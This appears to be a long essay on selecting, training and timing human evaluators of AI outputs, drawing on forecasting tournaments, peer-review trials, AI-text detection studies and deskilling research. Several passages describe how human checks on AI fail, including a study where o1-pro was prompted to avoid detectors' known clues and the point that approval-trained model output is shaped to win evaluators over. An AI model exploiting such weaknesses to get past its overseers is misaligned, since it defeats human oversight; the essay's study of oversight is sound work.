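In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined which traits predicted accuracy among 743 people who took part in both years. The participants were unusually able, scoring about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Even within this group, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with both intelligence and political knowledge. Its correlation with actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to take evidence against one's own view seriously, was only 0.10. Describing oneself as a "fox" who knows many small things, a style that Tetlock's earlier work had favoured, did not significantly predict accuracy.

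Two work habits explained about 29% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy, while ability, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10%. The habits were time spent on a question before forecasting, which had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, and the number of forecasts per question, which had a correlation of 0.49. A model that combined all of these factors with training and teamwork explained 41%. The researchers tested their models on the same people they used to fit them, so the percentages would all be somewhat lower for a new group.

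Revising forecasts was the strongest predictor of a good score, but it is also the predictor that applies least to evaluators. The project averaged each person's score over every day a question was open, so revising a forecast after important news improved the score for all the remaining days. When the researchers looked only at first forecasts, the benefit of revising disappeared, as one would expect. A code reviewer usually gives only one verdict, so the finding is more relevant to someone who monitors a released model and can change her mind as reports come in.

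A short track record was surprisingly useful for predicting later performance. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when people had answered about 15 of them on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Fifteen questions are too few to rank individuals reliably, but they may be enough to decide whom to test further. A team hiring evaluators could therefore take on more people than it needs, score them on the same items for a few weeks, and keep the best.

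### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can improve by leaning less in one direction, knowing more, or being less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to find out which of these happened in the tournament. In its introductory example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no information about the tosses, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will start from 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

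Noise can hurt a forecast more than information helps it. A forecaster might see two tosses and believe that both count when only one does. She then says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. She has as much information as someone who saw only the relevant toss, but she is certain and wrong a quarter of the time. Her average Brier score is 0.5, while the person who saw one toss scores 0.25. Someone who saw nothing and always said 25% would score 0.375, so she would have done better to ignore both tosses.

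In real forecasting nobody knows which tosses count, so the model has to infer these quantities from many forecasts on many questions. It represents all the evidence that bears on an event, past and future, by a hidden number Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of the evidence, Z. Then:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*, or how far they move together
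- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The effect of changing a forecaster's bias, information or noise depends on the other two. The researchers therefore calculated each factor's contribution for all six orders in which the three could be changed, and averaged the results.

They applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. Noise reduction contributed most to the benefits of training, teamwork and elite teams. This was unexpected for training, which was meant to correct biases. Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.46 toward expecting too much change, compared with 0.45 for trained individuals. Teamwork reduced bias more, from 0.42 to 0.31 among trained people. In an earlier account quoted by the blog Commoncog, Satopää attributed about half of the overall gain in accuracy to noise reduction.

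The training may have worked by giving everyone the same sensible routine. People who all begin by looking up how often something happens rely less on arbitrary first impressions. If that is why the training worked, a fixed procedure might help evaluators even when they learn nothing about their particular biases.

However, "noise" here includes more than random errors. The model measures bias as an average over all questions, so a mistake that pushes forecasts up on one question and down on another counts as noise, even if every forecaster makes it. Evaluators who all fall for the same persuasive but wrong argument would be making this kind of mistake, and adding more evaluators would not remove it.

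### Combining forecasts

Averaging people's forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average works almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information from the crowd.

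The project's best algorithm took a weighted average, giving more weight to forecasters with good records and to recent forecasts. It then extremised the result, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. This can help because an average is too cautious when people hold different pieces of evidence, as the coin game shows. Suppose one person sees the first toss, another sees the second, and both tosses are heads. Each correctly says 50%, so their average is 50%, although together they have enough information to be certain.

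A common formula for extremising replaces the average forecast p with pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). If a is 1, nothing changes, and if a is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and a team has to estimate it from past questions with known answers. If everyone reached 70% by reading the same article, the evidence supports only 70%, and extremising would make the group overconfident. Evaluators who all read the same AI-written justification are in much the same position, so a team should be wary of extremising their verdicts.

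Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, report that the best algorithms for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for about 86% of daily forecasts. On a similar measure, the average individual in the first two years was right on 75% of days. But combining forecasts adds less when the forecasters are good. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, write that algorithms generally have not improved superforecasters' accuracy by much.

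We would expect this if training, selection and averaging all remove some of the same noise. A team therefore can't add up the gains from each. A 10% improvement from training one evaluator might shrink considerably if her verdict is averaged with twenty others.

### Did superforecasters beat analysts with classified information?

The project is best known for the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which cited an unnamed participant. If it were true, it would suggest that good judgment can make up for a large lack of information, which AI evaluators often face.

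The evidence usually offered that superforecasters outperform intelligence analysts is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, it compared the project's best algorithm with the intelligence community's internal prediction market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and the algorithm was 34.7% more accurate. But the algorithm combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that no data directly compare superforecasters with analysts.

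The comparison also mixed the effect of who made the forecasts with the effect of how they were combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb Research, 2022) points out that the volunteers also had a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from a better way of combining forecasts. The researchers also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

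The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, either. One commenter on Arb Research's review gives the hypothetical example of a specialist on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Still, volunteers with internet access did as well as analysts who had secret information when both groups used a prediction market, and did better when an algorithm combined the volunteers' forecasts.

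Analysts' main product, the written report, is even harder to assess. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, had five other analysts read such reports and infer the probabilities they implied. The intelligence community's prediction market appeared more accurate than the reports, and reading the reports did not make the readers more accurate on average. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, replied that the comparison did not settle the matter. According to Arb Research, one of his reasons was that the accuracy of the readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they inferred from the reports. Five readers provide thin evidence, but the correlation suggests that the study partly measured the readers' skill. A safety assessment that calls a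 risk "low" has the same problem, because nobody can score it later unless its author gives a number.

Arb Research found few studies on whether good general forecasters beat experts in a subject. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Arb's researchers think expertise could matter more in machine learning, but they are only 40% confident in this.

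### How far this applies to judging AI

The tournament's conditions were unusually good for learning. Every question had precise wording and a deadline, and people who took part in both years answered 121 questions on average and saw a score for each. Code reviewers can get feedback almost this good, since bugs often show up within weeks. But a claim that a model has no hidden objective may never be settled, or may be settled only by a disaster. Mellers, Stone and colleagues note that intelligence analysts often work without feedback too, because their forecasts are too vague to score. Analysts also tend to react to the last public failure, raising more alarms after being blamed for missing a threat and fewer after being blamed for inventing one. Evaluators who did this would move their cut-off for raising an alarm back and forth without improving their d′, the measure of how well they tell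 real problems from false ones.

Forecasters also faced no opponent. Governments deceive people, but events in Syria were not designed to win the forecasters' approval. The output of a model trained on human approval is, to some extent, shaped to win it, and the tournament did not test whether training forecasters or putting them in teams protects them against such output. Discussion could even make things worse if one member is convinced by a persuasive error and passes it on to the rest.

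The training's most useful lesson for forecasters is to ask how often similar cases turned out badly, but evaluators need to apply it with particular care. An evaluator who knows that 2% of a system's outputs are flawed could give every output a 2% chance of being flawed. Her average Brier score would be 0.04, far better than any superforecaster's, even though she had not found a single flaw. This approach scores worse on difficult political questions, because their outcomes are less lopsided. A team that uses the Brier score should compare each evaluator with someone who always states the base rate, and should also measure d′. Earlier models' records are also a poor comparison class when a new model fails in new ways.

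Teams can recreate some of the tournament's advantages by asking evaluators questions whose answers will later be known, such as whether anyone will have to undo a code change within 60 days, whether a second laboratory will get the same result, or whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. It is uncertain whether people who do well on such questions are also better at judging claims that can't be checked. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found, somewhat encouragingly, that people who forecast well on one region, or over one length of time, tended to do well on the others.

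## Choosing and training experts

The forecasting volunteers were mostly generalists who looked up what they needed. That works for forecasting an Italian election, but someone judging an argument in quantum chemistry may not know what to look up, or whether the page she finds answers the question. A team therefore has to decide where it needs specialists, how to pick them and how to train them.

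### Where experience produces skill

Years in a job do not always make people better at it. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The work must be regular enough that the same signs usually point to the same outcome, and people must learn the outcomes promptly and often enough to connect them to the signs. James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing occupations. Livestock judges and weather forecasters tended to perform well, while parole officers and clinical psychologists tended to perform badly.

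Code reviewers soon find out if a change they approved crashes the program, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years, and by then the reviewer has forgotten why she approved the change. Ten years of reviewing should therefore teach her a good deal about spotting bugs that cause crashes and much less about spotting security holes.

Feedback in medicine is also uneven. A doctor who diagnoses appendicitis learns from the surgeon within a day or so whether the diagnosis was right, but a doctor who wrongly reassures someone with a vague pain may never find out, because the patient goes elsewhere. A team choosing people to check medical answers would benefit from asking candidates how often they learn whether they were right, as well as how long they have practised.

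Judging research plans offers the worst conditions for learning of the three. Results take months or years and depend on much besides the plan. Few rejected plans are ever carried out, so reviewers rarely discover that they turned down a good one. A senior researcher may have excellent judgment, but she has had few chances to correct it.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies of how people's hours of practice relate to their performance, and found some support for the idea that regularity matters. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. (Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so 24% corresponds to a correlation of 0.49.) None of these activities is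 much like evaluating AI, but judging a research plan seems closer to handling an emergency than to running.

### Specialists and skilled outsiders

Human scores on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions from 2023, suggest how much subject knowledge helps. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search would not answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the scores. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the subject got 34%, despite having full web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average.

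Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Assuming people either knew an answer or guessed, the outsiders knew 12% of the answers and the specialists 53%. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, the outsiders' score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 and the specialists' score to about 1.3.

The gap between experts and outsiders is larger still in the popular Diamond subset, which keeps only the 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. It would be smaller in most everyday work, since the question writers tried to stump outsiders. Checking an answer may also be easier than producing one, because the evaluator has an argument to follow. But the British freelancers who researched law and surgery questions for Recchia and colleagues also had arguments to follow, and they did no better than if they had accepted everything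 the model told them.

When GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, which was already higher than the non-specialists' score. Later models have outscored the specialists too. A team that relies on well-educated generalists to check difficult science is therefore using people whom models outperformed in 2023.

Credentials are a weak guide to how well experts review work in their subject. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for a medical journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most credentials, including academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal or statistics, did not predict higher ratings. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites contrary evidence that reviewers with a background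 in statistics or epidemiology earned higher ratings. Both findings rely on editors' opinions of the reviews, which may have little to do with how many errors the reviewers found. Giving candidates real outputs with planted flaws avoids this problem, because the flaws they find can be counted.

Good candidates may also be hard to find. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that very few people can write test questions hard enough to tell frontier AI systems apart. Such a person needs deep knowledge of a field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill at designing tests. They call this group the "evaluative 1%". They did not measure its size, but it could be that small. If 30% of specialists met each requirement independently of the others, about 0.8% would meet all four.

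Pay data are available for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. They earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for credentials and experience. Buyers evidently struggle to find people for the hard tasks, but the data don't show that better-paid people judge better.

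The shortage is probably less severe for evaluators than for question writers, because finding a flaw in an answer does not require designing a test. A team can also teach specialists how AI systems fail. In the example above, teaching all of them would raise the share who qualify from 0.8% to 2.7%.

### The dispute over deliberate practice

The best-known theory of how people become experts comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists how much they had practised. By the age of 20, the best had done more than 10,000 hours of what Ericsson called deliberate practice, compared with about 7,800 for good players and 4,600 for the least accomplished.

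Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, write that deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who works with one trainee and sets a goal the trainee can picture. The trainee repeats an exercise that gives immediate feedback, coming closer to the goal each time. Working towards a goal without a teacher is "purposeful practice", and simply doing the job is "naïve practice". By this standard, most evaluators have had only naïve practice.

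Macnamara et al. used a looser definition of deliberate practice that covered any structured activity meant to improve performance. They found that practice explained much less of the variation in performance than Ericsson's theory implied. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reports their corrected figures.

| Field | Variance explained by practice, as first published | Corrected |
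|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |

The last row is only weak evidence against training evaluators, because it comes from just seven results and 321 people. The first published correlation for professions was 0.05, but that estimate was so uncertain that the true value could be around 0.25, which would account for 6% of the variance.

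Ericsson and Harwell objected that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice. When they kept only results that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance. This rose to 61% when they corrected for unreliable measurements, which make correlations look weaker than they are. Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson kept changing his definition. In one commentary he had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including some of his own that he had earlier cited as support. They also cited a study of chess players who reached master level after about 3,000 to 23,600 hours of practice.

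The dispute matters less to a team of evaluators than it might seem, because the percentages describe differences between people. If every surgeon had trained for exactly ten years, years of training would explain none of the differences between surgeons, even though they all needed the training. Both sides accept that practice can improve a person enormously. Hambrick and colleagues cite a student who could repeat 7 random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. To find out whether a course improves evaluators, a team has to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest.

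### Trials with peer reviewers

The BMJ, a medical journal, ran such a trial on a task very close to evaluating AI research. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. They randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package with much the same material, or no training. Everyone reviewed one paper beforehand and found about 2.6 of the nine major errors on average. Those who stayed in the trial reviewed a second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after the second.

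| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Last paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

The trained reviewers found 39 to 47% more errors than the untrained ones on the first paper after training, and 17 to 24% more on the last. Even the best group missed more than 60% of the major errors. Training did not make reviewers noticeably slower. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports an average of just under two hours per paper with or without training.

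Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit had worn off by the last paper, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after their adjustments. That may be too pessimistic. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reports nearly the same numbers in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* Trained reviewers found 3.25 errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.20 to 0.90, which excludes zero. The trained reviewers had not got worse, and the gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers did better on the last paper, which may have been easier.

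A more serious weakness is that every paper in the trial was bad, so nobody could measure false alarms. On the first paper after training, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, against 76% of the untrained group. Some of this difference may reflect severity rather than skill. Reviewers can't find a specific error just by being severe, but those who list more complaints will hit more of the planted errors. If training left false alarms unchanged, the figures imply that d′ rose by about 0.3 on the first paper and by 0.15 to 0.2 on the last, but the true gain was smaller if false alarms rose.

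Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper pointed it out. Reviewers were particularly poor at noticing errors about the context of the study. A short course on methods may help less with these errors, since a reviewer presumably needs to know the field to spot them.

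Other attempts to improve reviewers have mostly failed. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the rated quality of their reviews. But the feedback in these trials was a copy of the editor's rating. A reviewer can learn from a low rating that she did badly, but not which error she overlooked. Experience did not help either, and *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines over time.

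Two evaluators can also see the same strengths and weaknesses but use the scoring scale differently. Psychologists developed frame-of-reference training to address this problem in staff appraisal. Raters score sample cases, compare their scores with those that experts have agreed on, and discuss the differences until they share a standard. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes the closest trial in research evaluation, in which Sattler and colleagues gave grant reviewers a brief course before they scored summaries of proposals. Cochrane is unsure whether a video course of this kind, tested on 75 reviewers, improved agreement.

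### People who recognise AI writing

Telling machine-written text from human-written text is a convenient test for people, because the researchers always know the answer. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tried to quickly teach people to recognise text by GPT-3, using instructions and examples. Accuracy reached at most 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had much more success by choosing people instead of training them. They showed five freelancers 30 articles by human journalists and 30 by GPT-4o. The four who did not use AI for writing were hardly better than chance at telling the two apart. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and all four did about as well.

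The five heavy users caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. The other four caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 52%, for a d′ of about 0.1. Yet the two groups rated their confidence almost equally, at 4.4 and 4.0 out of 5, so a team that hired the most confident candidates would have had little chance of telling the groups apart.

Russell and colleagues gave the heavy users no training or feedback, but these users' daily work had already met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. AI writing had regular patterns, and people who had asked a machine for a text knew that a machine had written it. Clark's participants, by contrast, had only a short lesson.

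This study looked at only nine people and tested how well they judged style rather than truth. Someone can recognise AI writing without noticing that it is wrong. The study still suggests that evaluators should spend a lot of time with the systems they judge, preferably on tasks where they can find out afterwards what the system got wrong.

### How skill goes out of date

The heavy users relied on different clues. One had noticed that AI articles often featured people called Emily or Sarah, and at least one of these names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. During the study, OpenAI released o1-pro, which tended to use the names of real people, so the clue was no longer useful.

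Another of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the articles by earlier models but only 17% of o1-pro's. This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The researchers then collected all five experts' clues in a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided them, and this person caught none of those articles.

The other four still caught at least 87%, though one of them went from wrongly flagging 3% of human articles at the start to flagging 23%. This person's share of AI articles caught had fallen only from 97% to 90%, but d′ had fallen from about 3.7 to 2.0. (With 30 articles of each kind per round, these figures are rough.)

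Evaluators of AI work face the same difficulty. A reviewer may learn that a model's invented references tend to be suspiciously recent, or that its bugs cluster in the code for unusual inputs. The next model may make the same errors without these patterns, especially if its developers trained it on the verdicts of people who looked for them. An evaluator who understands why something is a flaw should be less affected by such changes. In Russell's study, an expert who asked whether each detail was specific and served a purpose caught every o1-pro article, with and without the guidebook. One person is very weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

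### Skill lost by relying on AI

Evaluators can also lose skill through lack of practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents do less of the work themselves and lose the ability to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The operators of an automatic plant have to take over when it fails, but their skills fade because they seldom use them. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may treat a tired evaluator's approvals as evidence of good work and train the next system on them.

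Their paper is mainly an argument, and direct evidence is scarce. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study of clinicians losing skill after using AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises this study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It followed 19 Polish endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, when their clinics introduced AI that points out possible polyps. The share of examinations in which they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) or cancers fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, counting only examinations done without AI (95% interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

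Zhou points out that the comparison was not randomised, that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. At least one of the differences would have hidden a loss rather than created one, because the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous ones.

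A Norwegian trial found no significant drop in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI, over 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

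The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out some loss of skill. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24%. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors while they were using it, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and people who don't rely on a tool lose less skill from using it. Code reviewers who let an agent explain every change probably rely on it much more.

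Since nobody knows how large the loss is, it makes sense to take precautions that require little effort. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so a reviewer of AI-written code would still write some code herself. They also recommend that supervisors plant known errors and respond to misses with a break, a different task or retraining. People can still follow the advice to spend a lot of time with AI systems, as long as they do not hand over the judgment they are supposed to exercise.

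### A training procedure

No trial has tested a complete training course for AI evaluators, but the evidence suggests a design. The course would begin with a collection of cases from the current system. Each flawed case needs a note on what is wrong and which check would have revealed it. The best flawed cases are those whose flaws earlier reviewers missed. About half the cases should be sound so that the team can measure false alarms, which was not possible in the BMJ trial.

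Experienced evaluators then try the cases, and the share who find each flaw gives its difficulty. Trainees start with flaws that most of the evaluators found and move on to harder ones when they catch, say, 80% of them while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of sound outputs. These thresholds are arbitrary, but some rule is necessary because trainees learn little when they get everything wrong or everything right.

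For each case, the trainee gives a verdict, marks the flaw if she thinks there is one, and explains it. She then sees the correct answer immediately. If she missed the flaw, an experienced colleague shows her the check that would have caught it, and she tries a new case with the same kind of flaw in a different setting. This is close to Ericsson's deliberate practice, and the reviewers in the feedback trials never received this kind of training. Flaws should become rarer towards the end of the course, so she learns to keep looking after a long run of sound outputs.

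When a new model arrives, evaluators need fresh cases from it before they judge its real work. Producing these cases is likely to be the slowest step. Tests can quickly show which programs are wrong, but a research output may need two specialists to examine it for a day or more and then settle their disagreements. If the evaluators do much worse on the new cases than on the old ones, they should discuss which of their clues have stopped working.

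The team also has to test whether its course works, which it can do by having a randomly chosen half of the evaluators start later. If everyone judges 50 flawed and 50 sound outputs, detecting a gain of 0.25 in d′ takes at least 20 people in each half. A team of ten would have to combine its results with those of other teams.

### Gains and time

These estimates are based on ten minutes for a short program or answer and two hours for a research paper. The introductory day matches the BMJ workshop, but the amount of weekly practice is a guess.

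| Step | Time per evaluator | Likely gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Test candidates on 40 short outputs | 7 hours | about 1, where specialists replace outsiders |
| Introductory training | 1 day | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Practise on 60 short outputs or 20 research papers | 10 hours or 40 hours | unmeasured |
| Refresh on 30 short outputs or 4 papers from each new model | 5 to 8 hours | prevents loss |
| Practise without AI | 1 to 2 hours a week | prevents loss |

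The range for training is slightly wider than the BMJ results because the number of false alarms is unknown and medical papers differ from AI outputs. Practice on graded cases might add more than the introductory day, since it provides the feedback that short courses lack, but no trial shows how much.

An evaluator who catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 20% of sound outputs would catch 73% to 82% of flaws with a gain of 0.1 to 0.4, if her false-alarm rate stayed the same. A gain of 1 would raise her catch rate to 94%, but only a team that now uses outsiders for specialist work can hope for that much. Such a team can improve as fast as it can hire specialists, whereas training a new specialist from scratch takes years.

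## Giving evaluators more time

A team can give its current evaluators more time right away, while hiring a specialist can take months. Many evaluators have very little time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, they had three minutes per reading question. Extra time usually raises accuracy quickly at first and then slowly, until the evaluator has found every error she can recognise.

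### The curve of accuracy against time

Suppose an evaluator could eventually find 80% of the flaws in a set of code changes, and that 20 minutes per change is enough to find half of those. If every further 20 minutes gives her half of what is left, the share she catches in t minutes is

K × (1 − ½^(t/h))

where K is her ceiling, here 80%, and h is the time she needs to get halfway there, here 20 minutes.

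| Minutes per change | Flaws caught | Gain from the last 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 40 points |
| 40 | 60% | 20 points |
| 60 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80 | 75% | 5 points |

She would never find the remaining 20%, because she wouldn't recognize them as flaws. The formula is an illustration, and real curves are less regular, but chess and code inspection both show diminishing returns.

Chess is easy to measure because chess programs, called engines, now play well enough to grade every human move. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 70 points above her opponent can expect to score about 60%. According to Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a 2026 post on a computer-chess forum, engines used to gain about 70 points when their speed doubled, which is equivalent to doubling their thinking time. Today's best engines gain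 almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that near-perfect players draw most of their games, so their scores no longer reflect improvement. A test of evaluators that is too easy would also hide the benefit of extra time.

Results from chess engines may not apply to people, and the human evidence measures mistakes rather than points gained per doubling of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared two models that imitate human players, only one of which had access to the clock. When the humans were critically short of time, the model without the clock played better than they did by about 0.15 pawns per move, while the model with the clock came within 0.014 pawns of the human level. Time pressure therefore seems to make players' moves worse by roughly the difference between the two models.

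*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that the rate of serious mistakes fell more steeply with extra time for higher-rated chess players than for lower-rated ones. If evaluators are similar, a team with a few spare hours should give them to its most skilled members.

The same study found that players who spent longer on a move made more serious mistakes. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) also found that professionals' faster moves tended to be better, in games where each player had at least two hours. People think longest when they don't know what to do, and they are then more likely to be wrong however long they take, so the extra thinking presumably didn't harm their play. An evaluator's unusually slow verdicts are therefore worth checking again, even though she worked hardest on them.

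### Reading code slowly

In a formal software inspection, several people study the code separately and then go through it together. *Inspection rate*, a 1997 University of Washington lecture slide, gives a rate of 125 statements an hour for individual preparation and 90 to 125 for the meeting. Inspecting 500 statements can take 40 person-hours, and a million lines would take about 40 person-years. An AI agent can write 500 statements in minutes, so hardly any team could inspect all its agents' code this way.

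Code reviewers tend to find fewer defects when they read faster. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average. In 87% of the reviews done at more than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. They also found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review, and the study advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once.

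These figures count the defects reviewers found but don't show how many there were. Reviewers also have to stop to write down each bug, so slow reading could be partly a result of finding more bugs as well as a cause. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) addressed some of these problems by analysing two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Slower reviews still removed a larger share of the defects after the analysis allowed for differences in the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

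A careful reader at the recommended pace may therefore still miss almost half the defects. Adding another inspection session may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), changing the number of sessions made no significant difference to the defects found, though some arrangements made inspections take much longer.

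### Research tasks start slowly

The curve probably starts flat when an evaluator has to find her way around an unfamiliar project. Some evidence comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks published in 2024 by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with a METR researcher, reports that people achieved little in their first two hours but kept improving hour after hour. AI agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops.

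The human participants had eight hours and were told to score as high as they could. They could also use AI tools, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges may have raised their scores. METR later set the pass mark for each task at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for its successor, Opus 4.6, so the advantage people once gained from a full working day has largely gone.

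These people were doing research rather than checking it, but someone who checks an experiment also has to learn what the code does and how the data were collected. If that takes two hours, a two-hour review leaves almost no time to look for problems. One person with a whole day would probably find more than four people with two hours each, because each of the four would spend those hours on the same preparation.

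### Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers checked the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, an AI test, too quickly. The test consists of 2,500 questions meant to be at the limit of human knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists and offered $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump leading AI models, and that the roughly 13,000 questions that succeeded went to reviewers with graduate degrees. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set in the second.

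An earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the time per review at three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than about five minutes. They could check for longer, but this rule gave them little reason to.

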